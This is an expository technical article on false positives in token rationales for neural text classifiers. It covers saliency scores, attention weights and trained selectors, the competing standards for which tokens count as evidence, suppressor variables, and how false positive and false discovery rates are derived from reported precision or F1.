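# False positives in rationales for text classifiers: saliency, attention and trained selectors

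## Rationales and three ways of choosing their tokens

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. These networks process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

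A rationale is a subset of a text's tokens, presented as the reason for the classifier's decision. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires the selected words to be few enough for a person to take in and sufficient on their own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. A false positive is a token in the rationale that was not a reason for the decision.

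Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews, whose writers rate a beer's look, smell, palate and taste separately. In one of them the rationale for a five-star look is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Take an invented review in the same style, ten words long:

*Gorgeous ruby red colour but it smells faint and stale.*

Each word counts as one token, and the full stop is ignored. If a classifier for appearance alone labels this review positive, the expected rationale is "gorgeous ruby red colour". If the rationale also includes "stale", either the classifier used a word about smell to rate appearance, or the method that produced the rationale marked a word that had no effect on the label. The first is quite likely in practice, because people who like how a beer looks tend to like the rest of it. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings of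 different aspects, and they trained on less correlated subsets of the reviews for that reason.

People ask for rationales partly to catch classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, and this accuracy did not reveal the problem that a rationale did. The rationale for one post contained the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of prolific posters.

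More recent work applies rationales to individual decisions that somebody may have to defend. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) scores the tokens of suspicious emails, and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) extracts passages from European Court of Human Rights cases to explain why a classifier found a violation. All these uses depend on the marked words being the ones that drove the decision. If "Posting" had been a false positive, a developer would have deleted a harmless word and left the real fault in place.

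*MIL-BERT* (2026), a paper on classifying very long texts, sorts the methods into four families: selector-predictor architectures, perturbation of the input, analysis of attention, and analysis of gradients. After training, perturbation and gradient methods both assign each token a number, called a saliency score.

### Saliency scores

Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output for the class in question, say the probability of "good look". The network represents token $i$ as a vector $e_i$ of perhaps several hundred numbers, its embedding. The gradient $\partial f/\partial e_i$ gives the rate at which $f$ would change if each of those numbers moved slightly. The plainest saliency score is the length of that vector, the gradient norm:

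$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

A length is never negative, so this score cannot separate a word that pushed towards "good look" from one that pushed against it. Gradient times input can:

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where people debug a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the deep network's analogue of the coefficient. They call the product a reasonable starting point and then replace the single gradient with an average. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative baseline input $e'$, for which they suggest the all-zero embedding in text models, moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

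$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + t(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the text and the baseline. If the classifier gives the beer review 0.92 and the blank baseline 0.50, the scores of the ten words add up to 0.42. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

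Perturbation methods need no gradients. Leave-one-out deletes a token, runs the classifier again and records the difference, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a variant, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, on sentences from film reviews. Their networks included LSTMs, which read a text word by word and keep a memory of what they have read. Some words had strongly negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. In the unfavourable sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90.

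LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes many words at once. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero coefficients}$$

Each $z$ is one of the copies with words removed, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that gets smaller the more the copy differs from the original. A word's score is its coefficient in $g$.

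SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. Start with an empty review and add its words one at a time in random order. Note how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. With $N$ the set of all $n$ tokens, the result is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\Big]$$

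where $x_S$ is the text with only the tokens in $S$ present. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can run through. A beer review of average length, about 145 words, has some $4 \times 10^{43}$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. They showed that a linear regression like LIME's yields exact Shapley values if one sets the weights $\pi_x$ by a particular formula and drops the limit on coefficients; LIME's own weights, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb, do not. The cost stays moderate: the phishing study spent 1,000 altered copies per email on LIME, 500 model evaluations on SHAP and 100 steps on integrated gradients.

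These scores can disagree even when all of them are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole output, while Shapley values give each input half. Both sets of scores sum to the function's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to the baseline, path or deletion scheme used to compute it.

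### Attention weights

An attention weight is a quantity that the classifier itself computes on the way to its decision. A network with attention first turns the text into a sequence of internal states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one for each position. A small learned function then gives each state a raw score $s_i$. An operation called softmax converts these scores into weights, and the network averages the states with those weights:

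$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h_i$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The exponential also stretches differences, so a word with a raw score of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a word with a raw score of 0. The final layer classifies using only the averaged vector $c$. Lei and colleagues built a model of this type to compare with their own method and picked words by their weights.

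Since 2019, researchers have disputed that $\alpha_i = 0.30$ means word $i$ supplied 30% of the decision, partly because $h_i$ also contains information from the words around position $i$.

One pass through a classifier built on the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and later language models, can give several different "attention rationales". The transformer applies attention in every layer, usually several times in parallel, and each application produces a grid of weights from every position to every other. The standard small version of BERT produces 144 such grids for one text, and a rationale method has to reduce them to one number per token. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes the simplest way, averaging the self-attention weights of the last layer. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes the weights from the special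 marker at the start of the input to each word, and presents the highest-weighted words as the rationale. Attention rollout averages each grid with the identity matrix, so that every position also keeps part of its own content, and then multiplies the grids of successive layers together.

### Trained selectors

The third approach divides the work between two networks. The selector reads the full text and picks a set of tokens. The predictor receives those tokens, with everything else blanked out, and classifies from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

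$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\,|S|\big]$$

Here $x$ is the text and $y$ is its correct label. $S$ is the set of positions that the selector picks, $|S|$ is the number of selected tokens, and $x_S$ is the text with only those tokens kept. $p(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label given only $x_S$. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training texts and over the selector's choices, which are random during training.

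Suppose the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.90 from "gorgeous" alone and 0.95 from "gorgeous colour". The second word raises the log probability by 0.054. The selector does better to keep it if the penalty per word, $\lambda$, is 0.02, and to drop it if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The selector learns only from the labels and this penalty, not from annotations of which words are reasons.

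The penalty differs between published objectives. Lei and colleagues, who call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, measured prediction error as the squared difference in ratings and added a second penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the squared gap between the number of selected tokens and a target share of the text as its penalty. With a target of 30%, selecting three words of the beer review gives a penalty of zero, while selecting one or five gives a penalty of 4 before weighting.

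### From scores to a set

Saliency and attention give every token a number, so a person still has to decide where the rationale stops. Suppose the attention weights for the beer review are these (the figures are invented):

| gorgeous | ruby | red | colour | but | it | smells | faint | and | stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

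The top two tokens are "gorgeous" and "colour". The top four also include "smells", which ranks just ahead of "ruby". Including "red" requires taking the top six, which also include "stale", so no cut-off returns exactly the four words about appearance.

The other common rule is a threshold, which keeps every token above a set value. A threshold of 0.10 selects the same four words as the top-four rule. But attention weights sum to 1 however long the text is. In a review of 145 words the average weight is about 0.007, so the same threshold might select only one word or none. Anyone using a threshold on texts of different lengths has to adjust it for length.

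Signed saliency scores are ranked either by absolute value, to find the words that affected the output, or by signed value, to find the words that supported the decision. If "stale" has a large negative score, it comes near the top of the first ranking and last in the second.

The choice is less visible in LIME, because the user fixes $K$ in advance. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) avoid it when they evaluate scores in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human-marked rationales. They sweep the threshold through all its values and summarise the whole curve. That works for comparing methods, but a moderator or a judge needs one set of words. When Lei and colleagues compared attention with their selector, they kept the selection rate (the share of the text's tokens that the rationale includes) about equal for the two, at 13 to 14% for appearance and 7% for smell. Without such matching,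 the method that selects fewer words has an advantage in precision.

A selector outputs the set of tokens directly, so nobody has to choose a cut-off afterwards. A person still influences the size of the set by setting $\lambda$ or a target share before training. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) reports a selector that extracted exactly the percentage of text its designers specified. A penalty per token lets the size vary more between reviews, because the selector can keep one word from a review that says "hideous" and ten from a more roundabout one.

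### Reading a finished model, or building another

Computing saliency scores or reading attention weights does not change the classifier. Integrated gradients, for instance, only requires computing the network's gradient repeatedly. One can therefore apply these methods to a spam filter that is already in use, provided one has access to its internals, which LIME does not need.

A selector of the kind described above changes the model. Its predictor learned to classify from selected fragments, so the selector and predictor together form a different classifier from one trained on full texts, even when the two are nearly equally accurate. The rationales therefore apply to the new classifier's decisions and can't be used to explain those of the old spam filter.

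Some methods train a selector for a classifier that is already finished. In *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018; unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name), the user sets the number of words $k$, and a second network learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs on the full texts from the $k$ words that the selector picks. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) uses the original classifier, kept frozen, in place of a second network. Its selector picks tiles from microscope images of tissue rather than tokens, and both the kept and the dropped tiles go back through the classifier.

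Token scores can also be used to train a selector. DeYoung and colleagues describe a two-model system from 2020 that takes ordinary token scores from a finished model, turns the high-scoring tokens into training labels for an extractor, and then trains a separate predictor on the tokens it extracts. The new predictor makes the decision.

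## What makes a selected token a false positive

Counting false positives requires knowing which tokens belong in the rationale. Researchers identify these evidence tokens in three ways, which often give different results.

Under the human standard, the evidence tokens are those people mark when asked why a text deserves its label. Under the model standard, they are the tokens the classifier used to reach its decision. Under the label standard, they are the tokens that carry information about the correct label in a given dataset, whether or not any classifier uses them.

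Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, put the label standard into a formula:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, j : X_j \not\perp Y \,\}$$

$X_j$ is feature $j$ of the input and $Y$ is the label. The struck-out symbol means that the two are statistically dependent, so knowing the feature changes the probabilities of the labels. The model standard is harder to define. For a linear model, they count every feature with a non-zero coefficient as used, but they give no definition for more complex models.

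The header word "Posting", from the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, is a false positive under the human standard, because nobody who had to mark the reasons why a post is about atheism would mark it. Under the model standard it is correct, because the classifier relied on it. It is also correct under the label standard, because it appeared almost only in posts about atheism. The label-standard result holds only for this dataset, since the word might carry no information in another collection of posts.

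The model and label standards can also give different results for the same token. Suppose a classifier for the appearance of beer responds only to colour words. If a rationale for one of its decisions includes "stale", the word is a false positive under the model standard. But ratings of different aspects are correlated, so "stale" probably carries some information about the appearance rating, which would make it a correct selection under the label standard.

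The human and model standards are known as plausibility and faithfulness. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used. Later papers usually cite Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) for the distinction. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use it to argue that agreement with human highlights is evidence only of plausibility. A text classifier may reach high accuracy through grammatical quirks that correlate with the label but that no annotator would think to mark.

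Faithfulness is the looser of the two terms. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, cite the same 2020 paper for the point that faithfulness has many definitions, some tied to particular explanation methods. The most common is a removal test, which assumes that deleting an important feature should make the model perform worse. Several of the cases below show that this test and the ordinary meaning of "used" can give different results.

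### Two words where one would do

A classifier might compute an OR function, outputting 1 (ugly beer) if a review contains "hideous" or "ugly" and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, deleting either one leaves the output at 1. Leave-one-out therefore scores each word at zero, although deleting both changes the output to 0.

Zhou and colleagues use the OR function as a counterexample to tests that remove words one after another and watch the prediction. Removing the first word changes nothing, so it looks useless, and the other word then gets all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally, because each word comes first in half of the possible orders. Retraining the model without a word can also mislead. If the original model used only feature $x_1$ and a retrained one reaches the same accuracy with $x_2$, the result wrongly suggests that $x_1$ did not matter to the original.

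When either of two words is enough for the decision, whether selecting both produces a false positive depends on what "used" means. If a token is used only when the decision would have been different without it, neither word was used and the correct rationale is empty. Both words were used if the definition is instead that a token belongs to some minimal set sufficient for the decision. This second definition seems much better. Under it, a rationale with both words contains no false positive, though it is longer than necessary, which matters if brevity is a requirement, as it was for Lei and colleagues.

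The label standard handles this case well when applied to each word separately, since each is informative. The problem returns when a measure counts only what a feature adds beyond all the others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) accepts such measures for choosing which variables to keep. When used for attribution, though, they can give little or no importance to a feature that shares its signal with another, even when it predicts the outcome well.

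People miss redundant words as well. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) examined highlights from six datasets, including one of Wikipedia comments with personal attacks marked. One comment contains two insults, but the annotator marked only one. The marked words alone were enough for the classifier to give the same prediction, but deleting them lowered its probability by only 0.001 because the other insult remained. The unmarked insult would have counted as a false positive under the human standard if a method had selected it.

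### Evidence in an absence

A classifier can base its decision on something that is missing. Zhou and colleagues describe a set of images in which every positive example has a watermark on its top edge and every negative example has one on its bottom edge. A model may use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there, in which case an explanation that highlights the blank top edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a watermark could have been as evidence, and they criticise earlier evaluations that counted only the place where the watermark was.

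The same thing can happen in text when the missing word has a fixed place. Suppose every favourable review in a dataset begins with "Tasted" and every unfavourable one with "Tried". The classifier might check only whether the first word is "Tasted". Its decision about an unfavourable review then depends on the first position, so a rationale that marks "Tried" marks the right place, even if the classifier would have treated "Purple" the same way. Whether "Tried" is a false positive by the label standard depends on how one defines the features. The word in first position is informative, and so is the presence of "Tasted" anywhere in the review, but the second feature has no token in the unfavourable text.

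More often, the missing word has no fixed place. When a moderation system allows a comment because it contains no insult, no token marks where the insult would have been. A rationale can't include this reason because it is a subset of the tokens present. In the Wikipedia data, annotators had to mark personal attacks, so a harmless comment should have no marks. Carton and colleagues report that highlights cover, on average, 35% of an attacking comment and less than 5% of a harmless one.

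One harmless comment in the data reads "makes sense . have a good one ." Its human rationale is empty, and the classifier predicted no attack with nearly as much confidence when given no text as when given the comment. An empty rationale is reasonable here, but a method that always selects the top tenth of the tokens cannot return one. Judged against the human rationale, every token it selects from such a comment is a false positive.

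### A word that cancels noise

The hardest dispute concerns suppressor variables, features that help a model to predict although they say nothing about the label on their own. Let $z$ be the true label, either 1 or −1, and let $d$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. The classifier sees two features:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance.

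Suppose $x_1$ is the amount of praise in a beer review and $x_2$ is the number of exclamation marks. Praise depends on the quality of the beer and on how effusive the writer is, while exclamation marks depend only on effusiveness. Two reviews both score 4 for praise. One has three exclamation marks, so $z = x_1 - x_2 = 4 - 3 = 1$ and the beer is good. The other has five, so $z = 4 - 5 = -1$ and the praise reflects only the writer's effusiveness. If effusive people drink good and bad beer equally often, exclamation marks by themselves carry no information about the label. Selecting them is therefore correct under the model standard but a false positive under the label standard.

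Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) generalize from such cases in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. People who see a highlighted feature assume that it is related to the outcome. Checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions all depend on that assumption. Haufe and colleagues therefore define the statistical association property, which requires that any feature given non-zero importance be statistically dependent on the target. Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all violate this property in a two-feature problem of this kind. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

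The removal test for faithfulness does not detect the problem. Without $x_2$ the model outputs $z + d$ instead of $z$, so its mean squared error rises from zero to the mean of $d^2$, and $x_2$ counts as important under the test.

Wilming and colleagues (2021) imagine a disease equally common in men and women and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model corrects for sex. A doctor who reads that sex influenced the diagnosis may conclude that sex is a risk factor, or may know that it is not and dismiss a good model. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where giving weight to a protected attribute may remove that attribute's influence from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls the importance that methods give to suppressors "false-positive".

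One objection is that the model does use $x_2$, since deleting the exclamation marks from the second review makes the model call a bad beer good. A method that leaves these marks out of the rationale therefore hides part of the computation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend the principle behind this reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, though they do not address suppressors. They compare two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version changes features without regard to how they normally occur together, while the observational version respects their correlations. They trained a model on loan records and, for each applicant, replaced the highest-ranked features one by one with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. They conclude that an explanation should be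 true to the model when it is meant to show a bank customer what to change.

The other experiment, which had the opposite result, used real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it shares credit among correlated genes, even when the model ignores some of them. This sharing can also be unwanted, as when observational values gave body mass index some importance in a mortality model that had no access to it.

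One might hope that the observational version would at least reject suppressors, but it does not. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrates eaten $C$, on diabetes $Y$ (1 or 0) and on noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

The formula predicts a reading of exactly 125 for a healthy patient who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrates. After 20 grams, it predicts 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so diabetes is the more likely explanation for a reading of 125. Given that reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and observational Shapley values show carbohydrates as evidence against the disease. This does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Neither version of Shapley values implements the label standard, and Sarpong and Commey endorse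 the recommendation that every paper name the version it computes.

Haufe and colleagues answer this reply. If the beer reviewer became more effusive by one unit, praise and exclamation marks would both rise by one, and their difference would stay the same. The model's output is statistically independent of $x_2$. They therefore doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion.

Changing the writer alters both the praise and the exclamation marks but not the decision. Editing the text can alter the exclamation marks without the praise, and then the decision changes. A rationale is about the text that the classifier received, so the exclamation marks, $x_2$, do not seem to be a false positive as a reason for the decision. Haufe and colleagues are right that we cannot infer from this that exclamation marks are a sign of bad beer.

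A suppressor and a misleading shortcut look alike in a rationale, but they affect the model differently. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a shortcut such as "Posting" can make a model fail on new data where the correlation no longer holds, whereas suppression often helps performance. A developer who deletes every highlighted token that seems irrelevant will therefore damage a model that uses suppression, even though the same edit repairs one that relies on a shortcut.

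### Words that count only together

Negation turns the argument around. Imagine 100 short reviews that contain only these phrases:

| Phrase | Number of reviews | Label |
|---|---|---|
| good | 40 | favourable |
| not good | 10 | unfavourable |
| bad | 40 | unfavourable |
| not bad | 10 | favourable |

Half of all the reviews are favourable, and so are 10 of the 20 that contain "not", so "not" is statistically independent of the label. "Good" is informative because 40 of the 50 reviews that contain it are favourable. A classifier that uses only "good" and "bad" gets 80% of the reviews right, and one that also uses "not" gets them all right.

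Under the label standard as Wilming and colleagues define it, "not" is a false positive in the rationale "not good". This can't be right, because every annotator would mark the word and the better classifier needs it.

Like the exclamation marks, "not" carries no information about the label by itself but becomes informative once another feature is known. Both therefore fail a test of each feature separately and pass a test of what each feature adds to the others. These statistics can't explain why "not" seems like a reason and the exclamation marks do not, so something else must.

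Proponents of the argument concede part of this. In 2021 Wilming and colleagues wrote that in extreme cases the information may lie only in the dependencies between features, and they left a better definition to future work. Martin and Haufe state outright that computing importance one feature at a time is insufficient. They propose using knowledge of what causes what. In the breakfast example, their corrected values give carbohydrates no importance. But as Haufe and colleagues note, the full causal model behind a dataset is rarely known, and it is hard to see who could supply one for the words of a review.

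An example from Gjølbye and colleagues has the same difficulty built into it. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The classifier sees three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The PatternLocal paper treats $x_3$ as the suppressor because it carries no signal on its own, but neither does $x_1$. Whatever the value of $x_1$, $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product. The same is true of $x_2$, so a strict one-feature test would reject all three. PatternLocal can keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ and drop $x_3$ because it relates each feature to the model's behaviour near a particular input, not to the label across the whole dataset.

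The April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization* still describes statistical association as a necessary but not sufficient property of important features. The word "not" is a counterexample to the necessity, because it can be important through its interaction with other words even when it has no statistical association with the label on its own.

### Human highlights as a standard

Human highlights avoid these puzzles, since people mark "not good" without consulting a definition. They have the weakness that nobody checked them against a model. Carton and colleagues did so with two measures that researchers normally apply to machine rationales. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label the model predicts from the full text $x$, $x_R$ the highlighted tokens alone, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them:

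$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_R)\big)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both run from 0 to 1. High sufficiency means the highlights alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text does. High comprehensiveness means removing the highlights leaves little support for the prediction.

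The six datasets covered personal attacks, two kinds of film review, reading comprehension, fact checking and inference between sentences. RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer from the BERT family, was the strongest of the four types of model. Its comprehensiveness scores for the human highlights were only 0.3 to 0.5, so removing everything people had marked usually left much of its confidence intact. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler models. The more accurate model apparently used more of the text than people had marked.

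Some of the failures are human errors. In one fact-checking example, the claim is about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, but the annotator did not highlight the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Other failures have more to do with the model. For the sentences "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch" (both shortened here), the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Sufficiency was still only 0.002, because the model had not learned to decide from those two words.

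A model trained on whole texts may also do badly on fragments because it has never seen any. Carton and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa on highlights alone. In four of the six datasets, it then classified highlights more accurately than the model trained on full texts did, and in three of those four it also beat ordinary classification of full texts. By this measure, the highlights were good for fact checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, and poor for personal attacks and short film reviews. The low scores therefore do not prove that people marked the wrong words, but they do rule out treating human highlights as a record of what a particular model used. The scores kept changing during training even after accuracy had levelled off, while the highlights stayed the same.

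The number of false positives also depends partly on how the highlights were made. Annotators of the long film reviews were not told to mark all the evidence, and they marked 11.3% of the words, so a token outside their highlights may still be good evidence. For the short film reviews, an algorithm derived the highlights from people's ratings of individual phrases.

### Which question each standard answers

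The human standard tests whether a rationale resembles the one a person would give. This suits anyone who wants explanations that readers will accept, or who wants to train a model to imitate annotators. The standard gives a valid count of false positives only if the annotators had to mark everything relevant. It cannot reveal that a classifier is right for the wrong reasons, because it would have counted "Posting" as an error in the explanation when the error was in the model.

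The label standard identifies which words go with which class in a dataset, and one can apply it without looking at any classifier. It suits a researcher who uses the model only to find patterns, like the biologist looking for genes. Words that interact have to be tested in combination, and that test will let suppressors back in. Because the label standard ignores the classifier, it cannot show that a word affected a decision. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both the data and an explanation of the model support, which would keep "Posting" and remove the exclamation marks.

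A rationale claims that its tokens were reasons for this classifier's decision, and only the model standard tests that claim. It gives a definite result once we specify which change to the input counts and how to treat redundant words, but it doesn't explain why the model used a token. Haufe and colleagues list a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician who worries about features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to drop unused inputs. The developer needs only the model standard. The regulator and the physician also need the data to learn how the feature relates to the outcome. When an experiment plants the only informative tokens in a text, the two standards agree by design on which tokens are false positives.

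## How false positive rates are calculated and bounded

Once somebody has settled which tokens are evidence, counting false positives is arithmetic. Take a review of 200 tokens, 16 of them evidence, and a method that selects 20 tokens and gets 12 of them right:

| | Evidence | Not evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not selected | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

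In a 200-token text with 16 evidence tokens, a 20-token rationale that includes 12 of them has 8 false positives. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-evidence tokens that the rationale includes, here 8 of 184, or 4.3%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the rationale's tokens that are not evidence, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of evidence tokens that the rationale includes, here 12 of 16, or 75%.

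The 4.3% FPR and the 40% FDR are both calculated from the same eight wrongly selected words. The FPR looks small because 92% of the review is not evidence, so even a poor method leaves most of the irrelevant words unselected. The FDR is more useful to someone reading the rationale, who sees only the 20 selected words.

A random choice of 20 tokens would contain 1.6 evidence tokens on average. The other 18.4 would be false positives, so the expected FPR is 10% and the expected FDR is 92%.

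Some errors are unavoidable once the length of the rationale is fixed. If the method has to select 40 tokens, at least 24 of them are false positives, because the review contains only 16 evidence tokens. The FDR is then at least 60% and the FPR at least 13%, even if the method ranks all the evidence tokens first.

### Converting precision into a false positive rate

Few papers print the FPR, but three other quantities determine it. Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the text, $s$ the selection rate and $b$ the share of the text's tokens that are evidence. Let $p$ be the precision, the share of selected tokens that are evidence, so that the FDR is $1-p$. The rationale has $sn$ tokens, and $sn(1-p)$ of them are false positives. The text has $n(1-b)$ non-evidence tokens. Dividing the one by the other gives

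$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{sn(1-p)}{n(1-b)} = \frac{s(1-p)}{1-b}$$

In the example, the FPR is 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.92, or 4.3%. Random selection has an average precision of $b$, which reduces the formula to $\mathrm{FPR} = s$. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without the selection rate. An FPR of 4.3% is good for a method that selects 10% of the text, but no better than chance for one that selects 4.3%.

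Rates at different rationale lengths aren't comparable for the same reason. Suppose another method selects five tokens from the same review and only one is evidence. Its FPR is 4 of 184, or 2.2%, about half that of the method in the table, but 80% of its rationale is wrong and it missed 15 of the 16 evidence tokens. The FDR can also mislead, since a method that selects only its safest token may have an FDR of zero and a recall of 6%. A fair comparison holds the selection rate equal, as Lei and colleagues did for attention and their selector, or shows the error rate at every length. When two methods select the same number of tokens from the same text, the FPR and the FDR give the same ranking.

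The formula is exact for one text, and for a collection if all the tokens are pooled before dividing. It is approximate if precision is averaged across separate texts. Texts without any evidence, such as the harmless Wikipedia comments, need separate treatment because their FDR is 100% whether the method selects one word or fifty. Their FPR still distinguishes these cases because it equals the selection rate.

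### What papers report instead

Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is probably the most common measure. It equals twice the number of correct tokens divided by the sum of the rationale's length and the number of evidence tokens. Rationales with different numbers of false positives can have the same F1. The rationale in the example has eight false positives and an F1 of 24/36, or 0.67. F1 is also 0.67 for a rationale of eight correct tokens, which has no false positives, and for a rationale of 32 tokens that includes all 16 evidence tokens, which has 16 false positives.

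Intersection over union is the number of tokens in both the rationale and the evidence divided by the number in either. In the example it is 12/24. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to phrases. They count a predicted phrase as a match if its intersection over union with a marked phrase exceeds 0.5, and they compute F1 from the matches. A nine-word predicted phrase that contains a five-word marked phrase is therefore a match, although four of its words are false positives.

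In their results for Lei and colleagues' selector on film reviews, token F1 and phrase F1 ranked two versions in opposite order. The version trained with human highlights had a token F1 of 0.285 and a phrase F1 of 0.124. The version trained on labels alone had a higher token F1, 0.322, but a lower phrase F1, 0.012.

For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which has one point for each score cut-off. A random order gives an area close to the share of tokens marked as evidence, so each result needs a random baseline from the same dataset. Attention weights reached 0.606 on a set of commonsense questions, where random scores reached 0.594. They reached only 0.525 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, but this was a much larger improvement over random scores, which reached 0.074.

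Attribution share is the fraction of the total absolute score assigned to a given group of tokens. In the invented attention weights for the beer review, the six words that are not about appearance hold 35% of the weight. None of the six are among the top two tokens, but two are among the top six, so the same attribution share can occur with an FPR of 0% or 33%, depending on how many tokens are selected.

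Some experiments count the rationales that contain at least one irrelevant token. If every rationale has 20 tokens and 18% of the rationales contain an irrelevant one, the false discovery rate (FDR) could be anywhere from 0.9%, if each of those rationales has only one irrelevant token, to 18%, if all their tokens are irrelevant.

| Reported figure | Conversion to the FPR |
|---|---|
| Precision $p$ | $s(1-p)/(1-b)$ |
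| Precision $p$ and recall $r$ | use $s = rb/p$ in the same formula |
| Token F1, written $F$ | first $p = F(s+b)/(2s)$, then the same formula |
| F1 over matched phrases | none |
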